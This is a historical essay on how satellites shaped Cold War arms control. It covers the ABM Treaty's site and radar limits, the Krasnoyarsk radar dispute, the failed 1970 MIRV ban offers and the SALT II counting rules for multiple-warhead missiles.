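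The limit of two sites per country came out of bargaining and trouble with Congress, as Burr (2001) shows in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. Satellites had little to do with it. In 1969 the Nixon administration planned a twelve-site system called Safeguard, and its first funding survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie. In April 1970 American negotiators offered to limit each side to defending its capital, perhaps expecting a refusal. The Soviets were interested, which was embarrassing because the United States was preparing to defend ICBM fields in North Dakota and Montana, and Congress had little wish to pay for a site at Washington. Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for defending the ICBM fields, but the treaty allowed each country to defend one ICBM field as well as its capital. A 1974 protocol cut this to one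 site per country, which let the Soviets keep Moscow and the Americans keep North Dakota.

In June 1972 Kissinger gave Congress a strategic reason for keeping defences small. If either side built a nationwide defence, the other would add missiles and warheads to get through it. That argument did not depend on how good the satellites were. The satellites gave each side some assurance that the other was keeping to the agreement.

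### Why a new site would show

The installations around Moscow that housed the city's ABM radars and launchers were each roughly the size of the United States Capitol. The Soviets took seven to nine years to complete the system, which had only 64 launchers. To extend the same design to other cities, they would have needed more of these installations, and HEXAGON satellites photographed wide areas of the Soviet Union from 1971.

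In November 1970 a contractor for the NRO, which ran the satellites, reported on how they might detect such an expansion. According to The Space Review, the contractor expected photographs to reveal the new launch sites and support buildings first. A bigger system would also need many new radars, and signals satellites could pick up their transmissions. Those satellites would be even more useful for noticing improvements in quality, such as a new type of radar or a new way of operating an old one.

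Mobile defences were harder to monitor. In planning for a possible treaty, the NRO considered a worst case in which it would have to photograph built-up areas twice every six months to look for land-mobile ABMs. That would have raised HEXAGON missions from four a year to six, at an extra cost of $96 million. The treaty banned mobile land-based systems, as well as those based at sea, in the air or in space. Analysts still had to search for banned systems, but one confirmed sighting would prove a violation. Under a ceiling, they would have had to count vehicles that could move between photographs.

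The amount of warning also depended on how long the other side took to build. By the late 1970s the Soviets were developing a system whose launch facilities could be built in about six months, instead of the four or five years such work had taken before. A side that decided to break out of the treaty would then have given less notice, even though the text had not changed.

### Three million watt-square-metres

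Large radars were the slowest part of an ABM system to build, so limiting them gave the most warning. The negotiators could not ban them outright, because both countries needed them to warn of an attack and to track satellites. Article VI therefore allows new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar there can detect approaching missiles but is badly placed to manage a battle over the interior. An analyst can check both the location and the direction from a photograph and a map.

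The negotiators based the limits on other radars on power. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) defines a radar's "potential" as its mean emitted power in watts multiplied by the area of its antenna in square metres. The two sides agreed not to deploy phased-array radars with a potential above three million, with certain exemptions. A phased-array radar steers its beam by adjusting the timing of signals across many small fixed elements, so it can follow many targets at once without turning its antenna.

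The product of power and area is a good measure of how well a radar can search the sky. Suppose a radar has mean power *P* and antenna area *A*, and must scan a patch of sky of solid angle Ω once every *t* seconds. From a target at distance *R* it collects an echo with energy

$$E = \frac{P A\,\sigma\,t}{4\pi\,\Omega\,R^{4}}$$

where σ measures how strongly the target reflects, and the formula ignores losses. One might expect the antenna's area to count twice, since a bigger antenna both concentrates the outgoing beam and catches more of the echo. But a narrower beam has to visit more directions in the same time, which cancels the benefit of concentrating it. That leaves *P* times *A*. Because distance enters to the fourth power, a radar needs sixteen times the potential to search twice as far, and doubling its potential adds only about 19 per cent to its range.

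As an invented example, take a radar with a square antenna 20 metres on a side, which has an area of 400 square metres. It sends 150 pulses a second, each lasting 50 millionths of a second, so it transmits for 0.75 per cent of the time. If its power during a pulse is one million watts, its mean power is 7,500 watts, and

$$7{,}500 \times 400 = 3{,}000{,}000$$

which puts it exactly at the limit.

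Analysts could measure a radar's antenna in photographs and read its pulse length and pulse rate from intercepted signals. The power during a pulse was harder to establish. They had to calculate it from the signal's strength at the receiver, the distance to the radar and how tightly the antenna focused the beam, which the antenna's size and the radar's frequency helped them estimate. If the resulting estimate of power could be wrong by 30 per cent either way, a radar exactly at the limit might appear to have a potential of anything from 2.1 to 3.9 million, and nobody could prove a small violation. But a radar 30 per cent over the limit would search only about 7 per cent farther than one at the limit, so a violation too small to prove would also have mattered little.

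A photograph is nearly enough to show that a very large radar exceeds the limit of three million watt-square metres. An antenna 80 metres on a side covers 6,400 square metres, so it could stay within the limit only by emitting less than 470 watts on average, and nobody builds a radar that large to transmit so little power.

The rule had a weakness because nobody can intercept a radar's signal until it transmits. In 1972 General Lew Allen, who ran the NRO's West Coast office, remarked on Soviet success in controlling the emissions of an air-defence radar called Square Pair. A side could also run a radar at low power while others were listening. The agreed statement refers to "mean emitted power" but leaves unclear whether that is the power in normal operation or the most the radar could emit. The antenna's area was much harder to disguise, and increasing it required visible construction.

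The figure of three million came at least partly from American hardware. Another agreed statement assigns that potential to the smaller of the two large radars allowed at an ICBM field, and only the United States was building a defence of such a field. The figure still limited performance, and the two governments accepted it without inspectors because much of what made a radar powerful was visible from outside.

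### Air-defence missiles that might stop warheads

No comparable measurement was available for air-defence missiles, which shoot down aircraft. The Soviet Union had a great many of them, and if it could secretly upgrade some to hit warheads, it would have a nationwide missile defence without building new sites.

American analysts had already worried about this for years. In the early 1960s, satellites found the Soviets building launch complexes near Tallinn, in Estonia. According to Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain*, the photographs showed no missiles or electronics, so they did not reveal what the sites were for. Analysts gave the sites a label that covered both anti-missile and anti-aircraft use.

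The missile became known as the SA-5. By the late 1960s intelligence analysts had concluded that it was for shooting down aircraft, but people still argued about whether it could be upgraded to intercept warheads. The CIA official Sayre Stevens later wrote a classified account of the dispute called "The SAM Upgrade Blues" (SAM stands for surface-to-air missile). He blamed "defense technologists" outside the intelligence agencies for keeping the idea alive. The CIA considered the older SA-2 almost useless against warheads, but it knew less about the SA-5, which left room for doubt. At the talks in June 1970, after a period of evasiveness, a Soviet official said that turning the SA-5 into an ABM system would mean replacing virtually all its components. Stevens thought this largely settled the matter. The statement matched what the CIA had been telling American officials for years, though a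 Soviet official would presumably have made it even if it were false.

Article VI bans giving air-defence missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, and also bans testing them "in an ABM mode". An ability is hard to see from orbit, but a test is an event at a known place. On 7 April 1972 the American delegation listed three examples of what it would count as such a test:

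- A launcher fires an ABM interceptor.
- An interceptor flies against a target that follows the path of a strategic missile, or flies in conjunction with a test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same range, or climbs to an altitude that makes no sense for air defence.
- A radar takes measurements on such a target as it re-enters the atmosphere, or does so in conjunction with a test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same range.

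Radars used for range safety or for recording test data were exempt. The list was a unilateral American statement. In another unilateral statement, from July 1970, the United States said it would regard stronger air defences around the Soviet Hen House early-warning radars as inconsistent with an agreement, because those radars could track warheads at great distances.

Allen had to work out how to detect the tests. In a 1972 memorandum to the head of the NRO, he wrote that identifying "an ABM masquerading as a SAM poses difficult problems". The Soviets would by definition be hiding the programme, and they could leave out telemetry without giving the United States grounds for complaint, because operational air-defence missiles often flew without it. Photographs would help little unless facilities for nuclear warheads had some unmistakable feature. Allen thought that the American statement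 had committed the United States to catching the tests, and that doing so required a particular satellite, whose name remains classified. He also noted that past Soviet work on ABM systems had not been very hard to identify.

In 1973 and 1974 the United States picked up signs that a Soviet SA-5 air-defence radar had tracked strategic missiles in flight. The Soviets denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and pointed out that the treaty did not restrict radars used for range safety or for recording tests. The activity stopped shortly after the Americans raised the matter. Such tracking would have been only a first step towards an ABM system, and the later steps would have required visible changes to other components.

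The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* tightened the rule in 1978. It defined a test in an ABM mode largely by what the components did together. An interceptor, for instance, counts as tested in an ABM mode if an ABM radar guides it against a strategic missile, whether or not it hits, but a radar does not count merely because a missile passed through its field of view. The definition dropped the American criterion based on altitude but closed the loophole from 1973. Air-defence radars that record data at test ranges may not take measurements on strategic missiles, and the two sides agreed not to test air-defence and ABM components simultaneously at the same range.

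This was a reasonable workaround, since few governments would rely on a defensive system they had never tested. But it checked capability only indirectly, and Allen's objection still applied to a test the Soviets took care to disguise.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge phased-array radar being built in the Siberian forest near Krasnoyarsk. The Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, reported that it had been under construction for several years. Satellites did find the new site, as expected, but they took longer than expected, even though HEXAGON had been flying throughout. Still, American analysts did not expect the radar to operate until 1987, which left about four years to respond.

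The radar stood about 740 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. If it was for early warning, it plainly violated Article VI. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, a purpose for which the agreed statements allowed a radar of any power. The limit of three million therefore could not settle the dispute, and photographs could not directly show the radar's intended purpose.

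Satellites supplied strong circumstantial evidence that the radar was built for early warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* argued that the radar's orientation was ideal for filling the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage and not very useful for tracking satellites. Its design also resembled that of other Soviet early-warning radars. The Soviets probably chose the location to save money, because covering the same gap legally would have required one or even two radars in the far north-east, a long way from major transport routes.

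The exemptions left the United States considerable room. In 1973 it began building a large phased-array radar on Shemya Island, Alaska. When the Soviets questioned the radar in 1975, the Americans said it was for verification, space tracking and early warning. Moscow also objected to American radars in Greenland and England. A single radar could serve several purposes, and the treaty restricted only some of them. A limit on power can be verified from outside when power has a physical signature, as it does in a radar's antenna and signals, but an exemption based on purpose can lead the parties back to arguing about intentions.

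Secrecy was less of an obstacle than in 1972. In April 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a commercial Swedish company's picture of the radar, so Washington no longer had to rely on secret images to make its case in public. That September the Soviets let a US congressional group visit the radar. The group found an unfinished building with windows on most floors and no protection against nuclear blast, which made it an unlikely place to run a nuclear battle from. The violation was large and obvious, but it probably helped Soviet missile defence much less than its size suggested. The Federation of American Scientists considered a radar of disputed purpose a minor issue compared with the defence alarms that would follow if the treaty collapsed.

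Soviet officials knew their position was weak. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, which George Washington University has published, Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inward. Moscow halted construction in October 1987. Yet in July 1988 the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert still said the radar was for tracking "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. He offered to dismantle it if the United States agreed to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. A review meeting the next month ended in disagreement over the radar, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, and Washington threatened to declare a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty.

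The Soviets agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that building it had violated the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). He called the station an "open violation" as big as the Egyptian pyramids, and said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Demolition was under way by May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990), almost seven years after the satellite found the radar.

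## The ban on multiple warheads that was not agreed

One official reason for MIRVs was that they were a cheap way to overwhelm missile defences. The ABM Treaty removed that reason by keeping defences small, yet neither of the 1972 agreements limited MIRVs. The United States had about 1,710 missile launchers in both 1970 and 1980, but the number of warheads on them grew roughly fourfold over that decade.

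In April 1970 the American and Soviet governments each proposed a ban on MIRVs in a form that the other rejected. The simplest explanation for the failure to agree is that satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Some of the American officials involved thought this too convenient. They believed the United States could have checked a ban on flight tests without inspectors, and that the White House did not want such a ban.

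### Why some officials wanted a ban

President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965, and the first flight test was on 16 August 1968. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American archives, gives two motives for the programme. MIRVs were insurance against a growing Soviet missile defence, and they added firepower cheaply after the United States had stopped building ICBM launchers at 1,054. The State Department and Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, opposed the programme because they expected the Soviet Union to copy it.

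Soviet multiple warheads would be more dangerous than American ones, because the largest Soviet missiles could carry far more. *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970), a memorandum from the head of the State Department's politico-military bureau, put the payload of the large Soviet missile at seven times that of Minuteman. Officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), whose director, Gerard Smith, also led the American delegation, had predicted in 1969 that the SS-9 could carry up to eight warheads by 1978. At eight warheads each, 400 SS-9s could carry 3,200 warheads aimed at American silos.

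Some invented odds show why that number mattered. Suppose each warhead has an even chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If 400 missiles carry one warhead each, they destroy about 200 of the 1,054 American silos and leave about 854. If they carry eight each, the attacker can send three warheads to every silo, and the number that survive is

$$1{,}054 \times (1-0.5)^3 \approx 132$$

The attacker uses the same number of missiles in both cases. A missile in a silo is also a more attractive target when it carries multiple warheads, because one incoming warhead can destroy several, so both sides would have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

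Smith's remedy, which he called "Stop Where We Are", would have frozen the number of launchers and banned both MIRVs and missile defences. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, from July 1969, he objected to anything narrower because if an agreement leaves some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". He also thought a broad freeze would be easier to police, because any change would be a warning sign.

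Congress was worried too. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose an immediate moratorium on MIRV tests. That summer a House subcommittee held eight days of hearings, which led to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969). The Senate later voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Brooke calling on both sides to stop deployments immediately.

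### The two offers of April 1970

When the two delegations met for exploratory talks in Helsinki in late 1969, neither brought up MIRVs. Nixon had denied Smith the authority to do so. Smith later guessed that the Soviets were waiting for Congress to force the subject onto the American agenda.

In late March, with formal talks due to open in Vienna in April, Kissinger ordered officials to prepare four possible American positions (Kissinger, 1970, *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*). Three permitted MIRVs. The fourth banned them and also either banned missile defences or limited them to the two capitals. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official on the delegation's staff, wrote the resulting 82-page paper in three days. The White House then offered a conditional MIRV ban, and the Soviets replied by proposing a ban of their own.

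| Activity | Could NTM observe it? | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | Largely | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | No | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment on missiles | No | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors | | Required | None |

Each offer suited the side that made it. The United States had nearly finished testing its MIRVs, and completed the tests that summer. Under its own proposal, it could have kept making warheads and dispensers that it knew would work, and stored them in case the agreement collapsed. The Soviet Union had not yet tested a true MIRV, and the American proposal would have prevented it from starting. The Soviet proposal would have let the Soviet Union catch up in testing. It would also have closed American production lines, while the United States had no way to check what Soviet factories were making.

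On 20 May Smith asked Washington for more flexible instructions so he could explore how the Soviets would react to changes in the American position. His telegram appears in a source note to the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. In June John McCloy, who chaired the President's outside advisory committee on arms control, wrote to Nixon that the demand for inspectors exposed the United States to the charge that its proposal was unreasonable. He correctly doubted that anyone could negotiate a MIRV ban later if it was dropped from the package then, as it was.

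### Testing, production and deployment

According to a 1968 intelligence estimate, the United States could detect MIRV flight tests but could not tell which deployed missiles carried MIRVs. Satellites could not see inside factories either. Spiers wrote that verifying a ban that covered only deployment would require random inspections of the warheads on deployed missiles, which he thought the Soviets would almost certainly refuse.

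The alternative was to ban testing. A MIRV needs a dispenser, often called a bus, that turns and changes speed between releases so that each warhead falls towards a different target. No military would rely on a dispenser that had never flown for its deterrent. A test ban would therefore have prevented both sides from deploying MIRVs with confidence, without requiring anyone to inspect the inside of a silo.

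Spiers thought such a ban would have to prohibit tests of all multiple warheads, even the simpler clusters whose warheads all fall around one target, because a cluster test could disguise some of the work on a MIRV. It would also have to prohibit tests of manoeuvring warheads and of decoys designed to work inside the atmosphere. He wanted each side to announce its missile tests in advance and hold them on agreed ranges, where American sensors could watch them.

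Testing a new MIRV took many flights, which helped the watchers. The United States had flown seven MIRV tests of Minuteman by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the following year. If a Soviet programme also needed 28 flights, and American sensors had only a one-in-five chance of recognising each one for what it was, the chance of missing them all would be

$$0.8^{28} \approx 0.002$$

or about 0.2 per cent. Like Milburn and Watman's calculation for covert programmes, this assumes independent chances, and a disguise that worked once might work every time.

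A test ban also had to come before a side finished testing, because afterwards it could do little to stop that side from installing the weapon. Every American test therefore made a ban less attractive to the Soviets, who would have had to trust the United States not to install a weapon it had already shown to work. By the summer of 1970 the Soviets arguably had the harder verification problem, although they could learn something from American newspapers and congressional budgets.

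### Lew Allen's memorandum

A ban on missile tests would have left a possible loophole in space. A government could put a dispenser into orbit, call it a satellite, and practise releasing objects from it. American planners therefore considered also banning manoeuvres in space and the release of several objects there. But these bans would have covered American reconnaissance satellites, which manoeuvred and released several objects themselves.

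CORONA and GAMBIT satellites each returned film in two re-entry capsules, and HEXAGON was going to carry four large capsules and a smaller one for mapping film. In October 1969 Colonel Lew Allen, director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) staff, told the Joint Chiefs' representative on arms control that his office had failed to find a definition that would help catch MIRV tests without seriously disrupting the satellites. His reasons are in the NRO's *Impact of Collateral MIRV Test Bans on Satellite Intelligence Collection Systems* (1969).

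| Feature | Film capsules | Why it did not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Usually one a week | The interval could be much shorter |
| Drag | High | A MIRV test could use vehicles with a wide range of drag |
| Weight | About 250 to 800 pounds | A MIRV test could use almost any weight |
| Propulsion | A small rocket to leave orbit | Warheads in a MIRV system might have their own rockets too |
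| Radio signals | Tracking beacon and data on the capsule's condition | The signals did not reveal its purpose |

The most promising of these features was drag. Engineers describe how well an object pushes through air by its ballistic coefficient, which Allen called "beta":

$$\beta = \frac{m}{C_D A}$$

Here *m* is the object's mass, *A* is the area it presents to the air and *C*<sub>D</sub> is a number that depends on its shape. A film capsule has a low beta and slows down high in the atmosphere, while a warhead usually has a high beta and arrives fast. But someone could test a dispenser with blunt, light dummies instead of realistic warheads, and the dummies would come down much as film capsules do. Allen added that even very detailed knowledge of a re-entry vehicle would reveal little about the most important part, the dispenser that had released it.

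The proposed ban on manoeuvring was less of a threat, but Allen still objected to it. CORONA and GAMBIT flew as low as possible to get sharp pictures and had to fire their engines occasionally to offset drag from the thin upper atmosphere.

Allen's conclusion applied only to supplementary bans on activity in space. He did not claim that the United States would miss a Soviet ICBM flying down a test range and scattering warheads at the far end, and a missile on that path looks little like a satellite that has spent days in orbit. His office also had an interest in the conclusion, because a strict ban would have grounded its own satellites. Still, he described a real problem, because an explicit exemption for film capsules would have required the two governments to discuss what the capsules were for, when Washington did not officially admit to having reconnaissance satellites.

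Elliot Richardson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, was unhappy that the experts could not produce a definition and said he would try to write one himself. The day after Allen's memorandum, according to The Space Review, Captain Meceda pointed out that if either side could protest whenever the other increased the number of capsules on a satellite, the first HEXAGON launch would bring a Soviet complaint.

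### Verification as reason or excuse

In 1972 the official American account blamed Moscow for the failure to agree a ban on multiple warheads. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of briefing notes on the new agreements, the United States had wanted to limit testing and deployment, "essentially the most verifiable activities", while the Soviets had wanted to limit production and deployment without the inspectors needed to check them. This account is fair about testing and production. But both offers covered deployment, and Spiers had explained two years earlier that the United States could not verify a deployment ban without highly intrusive inspection.

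The Pentagon had more specific doubts. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969) is Meceda's record of what a colleague told him about senior officials' 29 September meeting on verification. When Kissinger asked why the United States should not want a test ban, David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, answered that it "would stop us but would not stop the Soviet Union", because Congress would never pay for secret tests and the Soviet government had no such constraint. Packard also argued at length that a ban on suppressing telemetry, which would have made Soviet tests easier to monitor, could not work.

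The Pentagon and the State Department also disagreed about whether the Soviets had already learned enough from flying missiles with clusters of warheads to build a MIRV. If they had, a test ban would come too late. Spiers thought they had not, and noted that the Defense Department disagreed. Doubts also persisted inside the NRO, where Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the office, described a MIRV ban in October 1972 as very difficult to negotiate and "difficult to verify today".

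These objections were serious, but they probably did not decide American policy. At the July 1969 meeting where Smith warned about permitted channels, a Pentagon official said that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would not accept either of the two options with a MIRV ban under any conditions. If they would have rejected a ban even with better monitoring, poor monitoring was not their main reason for opposing it. The civilian side of the Pentagon said it might accept a ban under strict conditions, but had not yet worked out what they were.

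At the same meeting, Kissinger accepted that inspection was important for a ban on deployment but wondered whether a ban on testing required it. Major General Royal Allison of the Joint Chiefs' staff replied that the United States would need inspection for anything that raised doubts. Smith then asked whether anyone had studied how much classified American weapons design would be exposed by a "screwdriver" inspection, in which Soviet inspectors would take apart American missiles. Allison said that he personally would accept reciprocal inspection.

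Others with access to the secret evidence thought inspectors unnecessary. McCloy's committee and Kissinger's own scientific advisers, among them the physicists Richard Garwin and Wolfgang Panofsky, agreed with the State Department and ACDA that American intelligence could safely monitor bans on both MIRVs and missile defences. Spiers made the sharpest version of the point in March 1970. The Soviets might refuse a test ban because it would leave them behind, he wrote, but that was "a negotiability problem rather than a verification problem". (Garthoff's name is in the drafting line at the end of the memorandum, so he probably wrote much of it. His later account of these events is therefore not independent of the State Department's case.)

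Nixon's preferences are clearer still. In October 1969 he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue on which he wanted to "hold the line", and he forbade Smith to propose the broad freeze. Kissinger had advised him in May that a moratorium on tests would limit his options. By the end of 1970, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, Nixon and Kissinger had already rejected a complete ban on testing and deployment, although their delegation had offered something close to it in Vienna that April.

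Kieninger concludes that the offer was designed to fail. In his account, Nixon and Kissinger proposed a ban to satisfy Congress and added the inspectors because they knew the Soviets would refuse them. He infers this from what the two men wanted and knew, and quotes no document in which either gives it as the purpose. The inference is still a good one, because the White House never offered a ban on flight tests without inspectors. It could have checked such a ban, and so could have offered it if it had wanted a ban and worried only about checking it.

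Kissinger's remarks to senators in June 1972 fit this reading. He said the Interim Agreement had confined the competition to technology, where he thought the United States had a significant lead. He was describing the same diversion into permitted channels that Smith had warned about, but as a benefit.

None of this shows that the Soviets would have accepted a test ban. Their own offer did not restrict testing, and in 1973, when they were about to start testing their own MIRVs, Brezhnev flatly rejected a freeze. The best evidence that they might once have agreed is thin. In July 1969 Smith said he had heard of Soviet officials saying that a MIRV test ban could come quickly while everything else would take time, but the reports came only from lower-level officials and he dismissed them as probably "irresponsible chit-chat". Garthoff has argued that there was an earlier chance in the autumn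 of 1968, when the United States had barely begun testing. He says Johnson and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, would have been ready to propose a full ban then if the invasion of Czechoslovakia had not prevented the talks. But Johnson had kept MIRVs out of his opening position to avoid provoking the Joint Chiefs, and he might have found it no easier to overrule them later.

The limits of satellites explain why there was no agreement to ban only the production or deployment of MIRVs, at least while the Soviets refused inspectors. But Washington's failure to offer a simple test ban in 1969, when it might have done some good, had a different cause, which was that the White House wanted MIRVs. By the time the American delegation offered a ban, the Soviets had good reasons of their own to refuse.

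### Warheads under a frozen number of launchers

Around 1970, when American deployment was just beginning, the United States had 30 MIRV warheads on ICBMs and 160 on submarines, according to *American National Security Policy*, a set of lecture slides from MIT. These figures are consistent with ten Minuteman missiles carrying three warheads each and one submarine with 16 missiles carrying ten each. Almost all the remaining missiles on both sides carried one warhead each.

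By the end of the decade, the United States had 550 ICBMs and 496 submarine missiles with MIRVs, according to the data it declared for SALT II. If we again count three warheads on each of these ICBMs and ten on each of these submarine missiles, plus one on each remaining missile, the total is about 7,300. Kieninger reports that the Soviet ICBM force was gaining about 500 warheads a year after the first MIRVs entered service in 1974. Six years at that rate would have added 3,000 warheads to the initial 1,600 or so. Another 950 submarine missiles, counted at one warhead each although some carried more, bring the Soviet total to about 5,500.

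| | Missile launchers, about 1970 | Warheads, about 1970 | Missile launchers, about 1980 | Warheads, about 1980 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,706 | 1,874 | 1,710 | 7,300 |
| Soviet Union | 1,709 | 1,709 | 2,350 | 5,500 |

These figures leave out bombers, and the 1980 estimates could easily be off by several hundred. Published totals from the period can also be misleading. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the launchers allowed by the freeze gave the United States about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet Union 3,700. The United States had installed far too few MIRVs by then to reach 5,900, so Haig was presumably either looking ahead or including bomber weapons.

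Some people blame the growth on the freeze, arguing that with the number of launchers capped, the only way to expand was to put more warheads on each one. Kieninger writes that SALT I "spurred the arms race" and forced the Nixon administration to spend more on strategic weapons. In May 1971, McCloy had warned Nixon that simple ceilings on missile launchers would allow a new competition in MIRVs.

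The United States had already turned to MIRVs before the freeze, so the freeze did not push it towards them. In March 1970, more than two years before the freeze, Spiers reported that the United States planned to have over 7,000 warheads by 1976, which is close to the number it ended up with. It had also chosen to stop adding ICBM launchers in the 1960s. The ABM Treaty did not slow American deployment of MIRVs either. Officials in 1970 generally thought the United States would need MIRVs if the Soviets had around 1,000 interceptor launchers, but it kept deploying them after the treaty limited the Soviets to 200.

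The Soviet case is less certain. American intelligence saw the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme in 1969, so it also predated the freeze. Spiers expected that without any agreement the Soviet Union could have up to 3,600 warheads by 1975 and up to 4,600 by the end of the decade. The estimate of 5,500 is about a fifth higher than 4,600. Perhaps the freeze led the Soviet Union to shift money from silos to warheads, but an ordinary forecasting error could also explain a gap of that size.

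The freeze may even have kept the Soviet warhead total down. The Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) cites an American estimate of 900 Soviet ICBM launchers in 1968. By about 1970 there were 1,420, and the freeze stopped the launcher total at about 1,618. Without it, the Soviet Union could have dug more silos and put MIRVs in them too. At six warheads per missile, every hundred extra silos would have added 600 warheads. The lack of a ban on MIRVs was the bigger cause of the growth in warheads, because a launcher freeze and an effective ban on MIRV tests would together have held both sides close to one warhead per missile.

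Nixon and Kissinger regretted the omission fairly soon. In April 1973, shortly before Soviet MIRV tests began, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* gave Nixon three options for limiting MIRVs. One would have barred the Soviets from putting any on ICBMs while the United States kept its advantage. In May Kissinger took Brezhnev a proposal to ban Soviet tests of MIRVs on land-based missiles for the rest of the Interim Agreement. Kissinger later admitted in private that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 Brezhnev and Ford settled at Vladivostok for a limit of 1,320 launchers with MIRVs on each side, more than the United States had or planned for the near future on its land-based missiles and submarines combined.

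## SALT II's counting rules for multiple-warhead missiles

The Vladivostok limit of 1,320 launchers with MIRVs was hard to check because a closed silo looks the same from orbit whether the missile inside carries one warhead or ten. American officials dealt with this by writing counting rules, which assign a number to an object that satellites can see, whatever the object holds.

### The Verification Panel's list

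In September 1973, before Vladivostok, the Verification Panel discussed five possible partial limits on MIRVs. According to *SALT Verification Panel Meeting* (Weiss, 1973), the admiral representing the Joint Chiefs thought the United States could not adequately verify any of them, while others thought the question was still open. The Soviets were developing MIRVs only for their new ICBMs, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. The CIA believed they would have to alter or rebuild silos to hold these missiles, work that satellites could see, but the Defense Intelligence Agency was less sure.

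Kissinger concluded that any limit on MIRVs would have to cover all the new missiles, even those with a single warhead, because the United States could not tell which ones carried MIRVs.

By January 1975 the panel had turned this idea into a list of rules, which Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, presented to Ford in order of priority. The first was that a missile type would count as MIRVed after a single flight test with MIRVs. A full development programme needed 15 to 20 flights, so the panel had considered permitting a few. But a side could test a dispenser's manoeuvres on flights that released only one warhead, and these would not count as MIRV tests. If the rule permitted five MIRV tests, a side could do most of its development this way and save the five for the final checks.

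The SS-18 was a harder case because the Soviets had developed both a single-warhead version and a MIRVed one. The panel wanted to count all SS-18s as MIRVed. Kissinger told the meeting, "Even on-site inspection would not help as much." He did not say why, but presumably a crew could change the front end of a missile after the inspectors had left. If so, the counting rule had an advantage over inspection, because it counted the missile as MIRVed whichever front end it carried.

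For submarines, the panel proposed that if one launch tube was MIRVed, every tube in that class of submarine would count as MIRVed. The Soviet Delta class had 420 tubes. Because the Soviets could not refit them all at once, the Americans were willing to add them to the count at 200 a year.

Some of the possible rules would have hurt the United States. Its Minuteman II missiles carried one warhead and its Minuteman III missiles carried three, but their silos looked the same from outside. The Air Force was about to put 50 Minuteman IIIs among the 200 silos at Malmstrom in Montana. If every silo in a missile field counted as soon as one held MIRVs, the United States would lose 150 places under the ceiling. Carl Duckett of the CIA pointed out that this rule would help verification, since a recognisable support base often revealed a MIRV deployment. The panel still gave it a lower priority. Kissinger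 joked that all the other rules applied only to the Soviets, which he suspected was why the Joint Chiefs had gone along.

Duckett also observed that the ceiling was so high that the Soviets had no real motive to cheat, though reductions would change that. Kissinger inferred that they ought to accept strict rules fairly easily. But the Soviet delegation at first rejected the American counting rules as unacceptable, according to a note in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, which shows the negotiating text as it stood in November 1975. The Soviet draft counted only launchers that contained missiles with MIRVs, which would have been more accurate but impossible to check from outside.

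### Four ceilings

According to a negotiating history reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the Vladivostok terms also capped the combined number of missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400, banned the building of new land-based ICBM launchers, and were to last until the end of 1985. SALT II kept these terms and added two lower ceilings for MIRVed missiles. The table compares the limits in the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* with totals calculated from the American figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Statement of Data on the Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979).

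| What counts | Ceiling | American total, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, submarine launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | 2,283 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 |

Weapons counted under each ceiling also counted toward the one above it, and each side could choose its own mix within these limits. (Ballistic missiles launched from aircraft also counted, but the United States had none.) To get down to 2,250, the United States would have had to remove 33 launchers or bombers. The Soviet Union, with about 2,500 by the American count of 1972, would have had to remove about 250.

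The MIRV ceilings left both sides room to grow, but they still imposed some restraint. In January 1975 William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, told Ford that he expected the Soviets to deploy about 500 fewer MIRVed missile launchers under the Vladivostok limits than his analysts had forecast without them.
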